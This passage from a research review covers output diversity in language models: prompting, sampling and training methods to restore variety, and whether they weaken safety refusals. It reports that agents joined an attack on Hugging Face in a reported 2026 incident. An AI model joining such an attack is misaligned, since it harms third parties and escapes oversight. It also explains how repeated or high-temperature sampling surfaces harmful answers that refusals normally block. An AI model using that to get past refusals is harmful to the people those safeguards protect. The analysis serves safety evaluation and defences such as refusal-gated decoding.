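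In this favourable case, the prompt may have given access to frequencies that the model learned in pretraining, or the model may have estimated the probabilities from facts about the states. Web pages mention large states more often, so a model that ranked states by population would also come fairly close to the pretraining frequencies. Testing topics whose frequency in text doesn't match their importance in the world would help to separate the two explanations. A stronger test would be to ask an open base model and its tuned version the same question, then compare the tuned model's stated probabilities with how often the base model gives each answer.

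A single list can also be far from the average. An illustration in the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling* gives California 0.25, Alaska 0.17, Maine 0.15, Vermont 0.12 and South Dakota 0.11. That leaves 0.20 for the other 45 states, including Texas, New York and Florida. Those numbers might be useful to someone who wants variety, but they don't match how often people write about each state very well.

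The base model's distribution may not be worth recovering when a user wants outputs to match stated odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as one in which Tommy reaches into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The right probability for red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Instruction tuning had reduced the entropy of the open models' colour choices by about half a bit on average, where the ideal entropy was 0.81 bits. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the right odds than any tuned model they tested.

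The base models had different faults. They put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, although some of the rest may have gone to other sensible continuations. Their probabilities were also further from the correct odds when the two numbers differed more in how often they appear in web text. A base model's variety therefore partly reflects incidental frequencies in its training text.

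Jang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B support the same point. When the target odds were stated, prompting the tuned model for a list matched them more closely than sampling single answers from the base model. The average distance from the targets was 0.06 for the lists and 0.19 for the single answers.

### A random string before the answer

If a model's random numbers are too predictable, one remedy is to combine many of them. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a random string and then calculate its answer from the string. The models usually chose one of two calculations. The simpler one works like this:

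1. Write a string, such as "k7Qz".
2. Add up the standard character codes: 107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365.
3. Divide by 10 and keep the remainder, 5.
4. For a 70/30 split, answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6 and B if it is 7 to 9.

The sum can be much less predictable than any single character. Suppose each character has an even code 70% of the time, independently of the others. One character would give a 70/30 split between even and odd sums. With ten characters, the difference from 50/50 is ½ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.005 percentage points. Misaki and Akiba prove similar results for more than two options and for strings whose characters depend on one another. Both results require uncertainty in the characters, so summing would not help a model that always wrote the same string.

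They tested five models on stated distributions and measured the error with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The table shows the divergence multiplied by 1,000. An ordinary pseudo-random number generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options, rather than zero, because 100 draws usually miss the target slightly by chance.

| Model | 30/70 coin, ordinary prompt | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
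|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

GPT-4o scored 117.3, the score a model would get by answering tails every time. The string removed most of that error, and the two models with the longest reasoning came close to the generator's scores. This qualifies Jang and colleagues' finding that sampling algorithms fail. Their algorithm depended on one number, whereas the string spreads the choice over many characters.

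The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't. It can also fail when a model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character. Supplying a random string from outside also helped, which suggests that these models mainly lack a source of randomness.

The string also increased variety on open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.2 distinct answers out of eight with the string, compared with 4.7 for a prompt that only asked for diversity and 5.6 for that prompt at a higher temperature. The model usually wrote a list of options and used the string to choose one. The variety therefore depends on which options the model lists, and nothing makes the choices follow the base model's frequencies.

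### Accepting or rejecting proposed answers

A program can also supply the randomness by making draws that the model then filters. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, to do this. If the target is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, a program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result. The model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability 3/7. Out of 100 flips, it would keep about 50 zeros and 21 ones, the required 70/30 split.

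The model still has to make a random decision about the ones, which models do badly, but its mistakes affect the result less here. If it accepts ones 10 percentage points too often, it keeps about 26 of them, and the final share is 35% instead of 30%. The same 10-point error in a direct answer would give 40%. The method still needs some variation in the model's decisions, because a model that rejected every 1 would produce only zeros.

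Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. Total error fell from 19.8 with direct sampling to 6.1, or from about 0.20 to 0.06 per target. Three other models also improved. Longer reasoning before a direct answer did not consistently help.

They credit the algorithm more than the prompt's wording, but their comparison suggests that both matter. With the accept-or-reject wording but no random coin, the error was 11.9, so the wording alone produced more than half of the improvement. The reason is unclear, because the model often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly. When they told the model how to calculate it correctly, the error without the coin rose to 18.5, while the full method still reached 7.4.

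When the target distribution is known, such as a 70/30 split, a program that can flip a fair coin can also sample from that distribution, so most users don't need this method. It could be more useful when nobody has written the distribution down but the model can judge how likely an answer should be.

### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues changed the model's probabilities by training. They used GRPO, which reinforces the answers in a group that earn above-average rewards. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every answer gets the same reward and nothing is above average. They therefore give each answer a reward of its own:

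reward = 2 · (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers (94%) are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94), or about −0.47. For each B, 3 of the other 63 (5%) are also B, so its reward is about +0.50. Training therefore makes B more likely until the shares approach 70/30. Apart from a small bias that shrinks as the group grows, this reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target.

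Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 80 distributions, such as biased coins and binomials, and tested on 100 targets from five other families. The error in the table is the median total variation distance after subtracting the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests knowledge and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
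| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward did best without harming general ability, but nearly two-thirds of the error remained on these unfamiliar families. It worked better on tasks with at most six options. A second training run, on prompts about coloured balls in an urn and national opinion surveys, cut the model's error by 80% to 92% on new prompts of both kinds and by 61% to 72% on a book-preference task it had never seen. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

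Verbalized sampling did poorly here because the probabilities the model stated were wrong, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target, although the model could usually name the distribution and its parameters. Copying "70% and 30%" from a prompt is much easier than calculating the probabilities of a binomial, so a small model may name a distribution correctly but fail to calculate its probabilities. Larger models may do better, but Jang and colleagues' successes with simple stated odds don't guarantee it.

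The training also requires a target distribution and a finite set of answers. It can teach a model to match the distribution of answers in an opinion survey or of rolls of a die, but it would restore a base model's distribution only if someone first measured that distribution and used it as the target.

### Is the loss beyond repair at inference time?

Karouzos and colleagues claim that inference alone cannot address the loss of diversity. They based this claim on a test that removed the reasoning step but still asked for one answer per call. Jang and colleagues' results are consistent with that test, since adding reasoning to a request for one answer barely helped GPT-4o either. But with the same weights, requests for a list or a distribution gave very different results, and Karouzos and colleagues did not test such requests.

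The paper's general conclusion is therefore too strong. The evidence much better supports its narrower claim that switching a Think model to direct answers will not recover its diversity. The successful fixes also work around the model's tendency to repeat one answer, using a list, a random string or an outside program, without removing that tendency.

How much diversity a prompt can restore probably depends on how the model lost it. In the Tulu 3 poem test, verbalized sampling avoided most of the loss from preference training but restored less than half of the loss from SFT. Olmo 3 Think would be a hard case because it lost most of its diversity during SFT on answers from two models. A direct test of whether prompts recover the base model's distribution would be to run verbalized sampling on Olmo 3 Think and compare both the variety and the frequencies of its answers with the base model's.

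## Does more diversity bring back rare harmful answers?

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during the same post-training that narrows its other answers, so a method that undoes the narrowing might also undo some of the refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern because safety training makes harmful answers much less likely than refusals but doesn't remove them, and anything that spreads probability more evenly makes them more likely again.

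Refusals are also unusually narrow answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement that the model can't help, with wording that hardly depends on the request. In one experiment, the model learned to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to answer them with a fixed piece of unrelated text. Both were nearly perfect within about 100 training steps, even on harmful prompts outside the training set. Narrow answers are desirable here, as they are for questions with one correct answer, but a method that raises diversity on every prompt will work against them.

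### How a small chance grows

Suppose each answer to a harmful request has a small chance ρ of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

This is the pass@k formula with harm in place of success.

| Chance per answer, ρ | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
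| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The calculation is the same whether the N answers go to one person or to N different people, so it applies even without an attacker. A diversity method can also raise the total risk without changing ρ, because a prompt that asks for five answers per call produces five times as many answers.

The formula requires the chance of a harmful answer to a particular request, which can't be determined from a model's average over many requests. Suppose 1% of all answers to harmful requests are harmful. If every request has the same 1% chance, about 63% of the requests will have produced at least one harmful answer after 100 answers to each. If the model instead always complies with 1% of the requests and never with the others, that share stays at 1% however many answers it gives. Using the average in the formula gives the highest share of requests possible for that average.

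Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition alone. They gave 50 harmful requests, with no change of wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, none of their three automatic judges found a harmful answer. When it answered each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, an ordinary setting, the judges disagreed widely about how many requests had produced at least one:

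| Judge | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The first judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the answers it counted were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. In a safety comparison that uses such a judge, a diversity method that produces more nonsense will appear more dangerous, even if it gives no more usable help to someone with bad intentions.

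Even at the lower figures, testing only one answer per request can easily miss harmful answers. If all 50 requests had the same ρ, a 50% result after 100 answers would put it at about 0.7%. A test with one answer per request would then find no harmful answers 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that refusal training may only make harmful answers less likely, not impossible, but the experiment covers just one old model.

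### What the training formulas predict

The formulas for preference training show how a diversity method could change ρ. The results below are calculations from those formulas, not measurements of any model.

Take one harmful answer h and one safe answer s to the same request, and let Δ be the amount by which the safe answer's true reward exceeds the harmful one's. Under typicality bias, the trained model's odds of giving h rather than s are

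π\*(h)/π\*(s) = [π_ref(h)/π_ref(s)]^γ · exp(−Δ/β)

γ is 1 when raters are unbiased and 2 when their typicality bias is as strong as the KL penalty (α = β). Lowering γ from 2 to 1 removes one factor of the reference model's harmful-to-safe probability ratio from the odds of a harmful answer. This raises the odds a hundredfold if the harmful answer was 100 times rarer than the safe one in the reference model, but lowers them tenfold if it was 10 times more common. Typicality bias strengthens whichever answer was already more likely, so it improves safety on some requests and reduces it on others.

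In Soft Preference Learning, setting the entropy weight λ above β has a less mixed effect. It raises the odds to the power β/λ, which brings them closer to even, and weakens the reward penalty on the harmful answer from exp(−Δ/β) to exp(−Δ/λ). The table gives the odds of the harmful answer for Δ = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Training | Harmful answer 100 times rarer in the reference model | Harmful answer 10 times commoner |
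|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias, γ = 2 | 1 to 220 million | 1 to 220 |
| No bias, γ = 1 | 1 to 2.2 million | 1 to 2,200 |
| No bias, λ = 0.2 | 1 to 1,500 | 1 to 47 |
| No bias, λ = 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

Removing typicality bias does little damage in this example, because the hundredfold increase applies to an answer that was already extremely rare. If people sent the two requests equally often, the total number of harmful answers would fall about tenfold, since nearly all of them came from the second request. A high entropy weight is much more worrying because it makes the harmful answer a realistic outcome in both columns.

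The last row also shows that safety training relies on the amplification that causes mode collapse. Under the standard reward model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the safe answer. If the two answers start out equally likely, a β of 0.1 turns that majority into odds of 22,000 to 1 for the safe answer. An objective that matched the raters' split would give the harmful answer 27% of the time. Matching the split is reasonable for questions on which people legitimately disagree, but not for a request to help with a crime.

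A developer could offset a larger λ by widening the reward gap in proportion. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 would require a gap of 10 instead of 1, which corresponds to 99.995% of raters preferring the safe answer. Ordinary preference data can't establish a gap that large, because it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to see even one rater disagree. The developer would probably have to add a separate penalty for harmful answers or keep λ low on prompts that call for a refusal.

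### What base models do with unsafe requests

The effect of removing typicality bias depends on how often the base model would have given the harmful answer, because the base model's probabilities are used as a proxy for how familiar a text feels to raters.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. They fixed the first few tokens of each reply and let the model write the rest. Harmful answers made up 0.2% of replies with one opening and 42.4% with another. An apologetic opening made the model refuse even harmless requests, such as one about stopping a Python process.

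The base model had therefore learned both to refuse and to comply before any post-training. Its training text included documents with refusals in the style of an AI assistant, and after an apologetic opening its internal states became more similar to those it had when processing such documents. The ratio of harmful to safe answers depends on how the answer begins, so there is no single value to put into the formula.

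What a method is meant to restore therefore matters for safety. Someone who wants more variety among good answers has no reason to want the base model's behaviour on harmful requests, but restoring the base model's own distribution would bring back its compliance with those requests along with its variety, unless they were excluded.

### Spreading probability only among good answers

Many diversity methods, such as DivPO and MODA, favour an unusual answer only if its quality is high enough. MODA sets its threshold from five of the original model's answers to the prompt. If all five are refusals and the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, a harmful answer gets a negative quality reward and no diversity reward.

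This protection depends on the quality of the reward model. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness could score a detailed harmful answer above a refusal. The harmful answer would pass the threshold and receive the largest diversity reward because it is the only answer unlike the others.

DARLING has no threshold. It multiplies each answer's quality by its diversity, which lowers the reward for refusals because they nearly all mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times, with seven refusals of quality 0.9 and one harmful answer of quality 0.2. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The harmful answer differs from all seven and gets the full 0.2. Training would make the harmful answer more likely even though the reward model scored it far below the refusals.

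This example is also an inference, and it applies only if the training prompts include harmful requests. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving those prompts out of the diversity training or by giving harmful answers a quality score of exactly zero.

QEMPO's constraint applies only to the average reward, so it gives weaker protection than a threshold for each answer. If the required average is 0.90, a model that scores 0.92 on 98% of its answers and 0 on the other 2% still passes, with an average of 0.902. It passes whether the answers that score 0 are harmful or just dull.

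### Scoring the best of k answers

Pass@k training raises a related concern because it scores a group of answers by the best one, while a chat user normally sees a single answer that nobody has checked.

The graded form of PKPO makes the risk easy to calculate. Suppose one model always scores 0.8. Another scores 0.9 on 90% of its answers, but the other 10% are harmful and score −1.

| Model | Average score of one answer | Expected best of four |
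|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, with 10% harmful | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Ordinary training favours the first, safer model, while training on the best of four answers favours the second. Increasing the penalty for harmful answers hardly helps, because all four answers are harmful in only one group in 10,000. A harmful answer would have to score below about −1,000 before best-of-four training favoured the safer model.

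Whether a rare bad answer matters depends on how people use the model's output. A mathematician who generates 100 proofs and keeps the one that a proof checker accepts isn't harmed by the other 99. A bad answer matters if it reaches a user unchecked. It also matters if the model is an agent whose attempts have side effects, such as deleted files or sent messages, because choosing the best attempt afterwards doesn't undo the others.

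The evidence so far concerns wrong answers rather than harmful ones. PKPO slightly lowered pass@1 on maths and programming, but Walder and Karkhanis's experiments do not show that the training weakens refusals. A developer who applied the method to chat could also switch to k = 1 for the last part of training, which would penalise every bad answer again.

### Verbalized sampling on harmful requests

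*Verbalized Sampling* reports the most direct safety test of a diversity method. It tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, on 353 harmful prompts from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT and scored the responses with the benchmark's automatic judge.

| Prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct | 98.22% |
| Direct, with reasoning | 98.58% |
| One at a time in a conversation | 98.60% |
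| List | 97.20% |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45% |
| Verbalized, with reasoning | 97.81% |
| Verbalized, over several turns | 97.91% |

Verbalized sampling lowered the refusal rate by 0.77 percentage points compared with direct prompting. The team reports that the differences are not statistically significant and concludes that the method doesn't bypass safety training. Asking for a plain list of answers produced the lowest refusal rate, so asking for probabilities as well doesn't appear to add risk. If the small drop is real, it probably comes from asking for several answers at once.

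The result fits the team's theory that typicality bias acts as a tiebreaker. Refusing a harmful request and complying with it aren't tied, because post-training rewards refusals much more. The tuned model's most likely reply to a request for five answers can therefore be five refusals. In one example, a question about starting a forest fire produced several refusals that differed in wording and reasoning: a plain statement that the model couldn't help, a warning that arson is illegal and dangerous, and an appeal to protect nature.

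It also shows that verbalized sampling doesn't restore the base model's distribution on every prompt. If it did, the model would lose the refusals that post-training added.

The test gives good evidence against a large fall in refusals on plainly worded harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. The share of answers that were not refusals rose from 1.78% to 2.55%, an increase of more than two-fifths. With 353 prompts and six models, that rise is only about 16 of 2,118 combinations of prompt and model, and the test is too small to show whether it is a real effect or chance.

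Changes in smaller rates are even harder to detect. Suppose a method raised the chance of a very dangerous answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. A single test of 2,118 answers would contain 0.2 such answers on average, so it would most likely show no change. But a service that received a million such requests would go from about one dangerous answer to about 100. Testers would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer at the rate of one in 10,000.

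Averages can also hide how bad the failures are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured the toxicity of fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models' answers, excluding refusals. The mean was fairly low, around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. The same model could also give two quite different answers to one prompt, so the paper recommends repeating safety tests. Two prompting methods could have the same refusal rate and mean toxicity even if one produced more of the worst answers.

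### Refusals at high temperature

A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the possible tokens at every step, including the first few, where a refusal usually begins. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that a model starts with an apology rather than one particular alternative. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, which reduces them to about 32 to 1. The probability of the alternative rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and the model may have several more chances to abandon the refusal at later tokens.

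In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how many refusals persist when answers are sampled instead of decoded greedily. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer and drew ten samples at each of several temperatures. They filtered out unlikely tokens to keep the text readable. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

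At a temperature of 2, the models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across combinations of model and benchmark. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts had at least one coherent non-refusal among their ten samples. Refusals are therefore noticeably less reliable at this temperature, even when only coherent answers are counted.

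If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, the repeated-sampling formula predicts that 57% of them would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed figures are lower partly because some of the lost refusals turned into incoherent text. Failures also probably cluster on particular prompts, which an average over all prompts would hide.

These figures measure lost refusals, and a lost refusal isn't always harmful. Slightly more than half of the prompts were ones a model should answer, and models wrongly refuse some of these. Sampling improves the output when it turns such a refusal into an ordinary answer.

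The researchers measured harm directly on prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples for these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. Howard and colleagues describe this risk as low, which is true for a single answer. But if every answer had a 1.40% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would be about 13%.

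Both comparisons count changes in only one direction. The first includes only prompts whose greedy answer was a refusal, so sampling can only reduce refusals, and the second includes only prompts whose greedy answer was harmless, so sampling can only add harm. The second figure would also rise if the judge occasionally mislabeled harmless samples as harmful. Neither comparison counts prompts where the greedy answer was harmful but some samples were safe, so they don't show the net effect of temperature on harm.

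The first few tokens seem to matter most in determining whether a model refuses. On one benchmark, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began with the same few words of apology. At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known way of starting a refusal. The others used different refusal wording and activated one of the model's internal features for refusing only about half as often. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the opening strongly affects whether a base model refuses.

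The uniformity of refusals also makes them easy to protect. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The model starts its answer with greedy decoding.
2. A program compares the first tokens with a list of known refusal openings.
3. If they still match, greedy decoding continues and the user receives the refusal.
4. If they stop matching, the program discards this text and samples a new answer at the high temperature.

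The gate raised the share of refusals kept at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model hadn't refused still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, so their answers stayed as varied as before. The extra step added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for those prompts.

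Separate classifiers that screen prompts for harm kept a similar share of refusals but reduced variety more than the gate did. On one benchmark, they switched the model to greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts it would have answered. These classifiers look for dangerous subjects, while the gate checks what the model was about to do.

The gate can't improve on the model's greedy answer. If that answer is harmful, the gate provides no protection, and if it is an unnecessary refusal, the gate keeps it. Still, a developer can use the gate to allow variety on most prompts while limiting it in refusals, at least when a program controls the sampling.

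### Models trained for diversity

The tests of verbalized sampling and high temperature did not change the models' weights. There appears to be no published test of whether a model trained for diversity, with a method such as Soft Preference Learning, DivPO, DARLING or pass@k training, refuses fewer harmful requests than the same model trained without it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes making AI safe without making it homogeneous as an understudied problem.

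The high-temperature and verbalized sampling results are poor substitutes for such a test. Raising the temperature flattens every token's probabilities regardless of the answer's quality, while most of the training methods also reward quality. Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, so it leaves the learned preference for refusals in place, but training can weaken that preference.

Annotation-anchored training could unintentionally weaken refusals. Its fine-tuning teaches the model to write answers from tags but doesn't directly teach it which tags to choose. If a developer added refusals to the fine-tuning examples, the model would learn to write a refusal when the tags indicate one. But it might still choose tags much as the base model did, and the base model sometimes complies with harmful requests. The developer could probably fix this by also training the choice of tags on harmful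 prompts, though that would make the tags less diverse on those prompts.

A test of whether diversity training brings back rare harmful answers would need a control model that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* indicates that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when diversity isn't the goal, so a fall in refusals after diversity training could come from the extra training itself.

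## When does more diversity make AI systems safer?

Developers can only fix the unsafe answers they know about. Hundreds of responses to one harmful request may be almost all near-identical refusals, so a test can use a lot of computing power and reveal nothing new. Varied sampling makes the rare unsafe answers easier to find.

### Finding failures before release

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* tests this on four open Llama 2 and Qwen models, with 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. On average, 64 ordinary samples included at least one unsafe answer for 70% of the prompts. When the 64 samples differed more in meaning, this rose to 96%, about the same as with 1,024 ordinary samples.

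The researchers then trained a model to prefer refusals to the unsafe answers they had found. They repeated this with unsafe answers from three sources and tested each model by drawing 64 ordinary samples per prompt. Diverse beam search, an older method, produced answers that were more alike in meaning.

| Source of the unsafe answers | Prompts with an unsafe answer after training |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 75% |
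| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Samples varied in meaning | 24% |

These percentages are shares of prompts, not of answers. If every prompt carried the same risk, the drop from 75% to 24% would mean the chance of each sampled answer being unsafe fell from about 2.1% to 0.4%.

This is good evidence that varied failures make useful training data, but it comes from one model. The varied samples also usually contained more unsafe answers per prompt than the ordinary samples did, so the amount of data may explain part of the gain. The comparison covers only harmful prompts, so a model that also refused harmless requests would still score well.

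The argument supports variety in testing rather than in the released model. After the extra training, the model should respond to harmful requests in fewer ways. Releasing a more varied model would make failures easier for testers to find, but users would also run into them more often.

### Choosing among candidates

Variety can also help after release if a system samples several answers and uses the best one. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe and the system samples four. If the four are always identical, the user gets an unsafe answer 5% of the time, however good the selector is. If they are independent and the selector always picks a safe answer when there is one, the user gets an unsafe answer about six times in a million, when all four are unsafe. But a selector might pick an unsafe answer whenever there is one, perhaps because it is more detailed. The risk then rises to 19%,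 the chance that at least one of the four is unsafe.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) links low variety among candidates to more unsafe selections. However, its tests also steered the candidates towards harm, so they don't isolate the effect of ordinary low variety.

A system can also add variety without losing the model's usual answer. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about data tables in which several agents work in parallel. All but one get a short persona that changes how they approach the question. The last has none, which keeps the model's most likely answer among the candidates. On a harmful request that answer would normally be a refusal, so the same design should leave at least one safe candidate to select.

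### Failing together

The strongest theoretical argument for diversity is about many copies of a model working at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. They might fail independently, or they might all fail on the same day.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
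| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

Whether diversity makes AI systems safer depends on the kind of harm people are trying to prevent. If copies of a model fail independently, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail at once, but far more likely that at least one will. This is safer when other copies can cover for the one that fails, as when several agents review the same software, but more dangerous when one failure is enough to cause the harm, as when an agent publishes instructions for a weapon.

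Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same system. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because they all make the same errors.

Sampling makes copies of one model only partly independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a model is always right except on one input in 1,000, where it is wrong 60% of the time. If 1,000 copies vote on that input, about 600 will be wrong, and the majority will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. The vote would almost certainly be right if more variety lowered the error rate on that input to 40%, but it would still be wrong if the rate fell only to 55%.

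Using different models doesn't guarantee independent failures either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same missile-launch program with 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million test inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

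Redundancy still helped, as a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote among three failed on 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The experiment also compared different combinations of agent, model and language, not repeated samples from one model.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much extra agents can help. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's deviation from the right action, and c the average correlation between agents. The variance of the average deviation of N agents is

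(1 − c) · σ²/N + c · σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In a trading experiment with seven models, the second term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of similar agents would remove only about half of that variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The capability result is tentative because the 21 pairs came from only seven models.

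In simulated markets, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders, so agreement was not always harmful. But when the researchers gave every agent commentary wrongly claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline once language models had replaced all the random traders. Variety would help in that case only if it led some agents to doubt the commentary.

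Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with each other joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents ran on several models, so the incident doesn't show how much shared weights contributed.

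### Does varied text mean varied behaviour?

More varied output is not necessarily safer, because a model can make the same mistake in many different words. A thousand differently worded reports could all contain the same wrong figure. Most research on restoring diversity measures differences in text, which may have little to do with differences in behaviour.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found evidence for this objection. They compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. After correction for chance, the rate of shared failure was 0.141 for the pairs whose open-ended answers were most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs that differed most.

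A measure based on file compression did better. Two texts with similar patterns compress more efficiently together than separately, even when their meanings differ. On this measure, adjusted for how often each character appears, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. This is a correlation across pairs of different models, so it doesn't show that a prompt or training method could make copies of one model fail differently. But it is a good reason not to treat semantic diversity as a measure of safety.

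Games that require copies of a model to act differently are a more direct test. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. At temperature 0, the pair never finished, even when one copy was the leader and the other the follower.

A higher temperature made the two copies choose different balls on some steps, but it can only help so much. Two copies that draw independently from the same distribution over eight balls choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and with two balls left, at most 1/2 of the time. The extra randomness also made the copies worse at games in which both had to choose the same ball. They did much better when each copy read the scene and its own role, then worked out how to divide the task. This method succeeded 99.6% of the time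 across the full set of games, compared with 71.1% when each copy tried to predict the other.

Some recent models need less help making different choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was playing against a copy of itself. In games where the best result required different choices, several small Gemma models scored close to the worst possible outcome, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the standard game-theory benchmark in nearly all the two-player games.

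Personas can also change a model's actions, but they don't always make them more varied. In the trading tests in *THEATRON* (2026), a GPT model without a persona held Apple shares in 90% of its decisions, and it traded much more often with an overconfident persona. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash traded Tesla shares with that persona, it took the same 102 actions in all five runs.

Sets of personas designed to differ seem more promising. In *Persona Generators* (2026), ordinary personas stayed polite and cooperative after a distracted driver badly damaged their car, while the more varied ones also showed frustration and coped in different ways. Verbalized sampling moved simulated donations closer to the real distribution, so it changed choices as well as wording. But both results come from role-play, and neither shows that the model would make different mistakes in real work.

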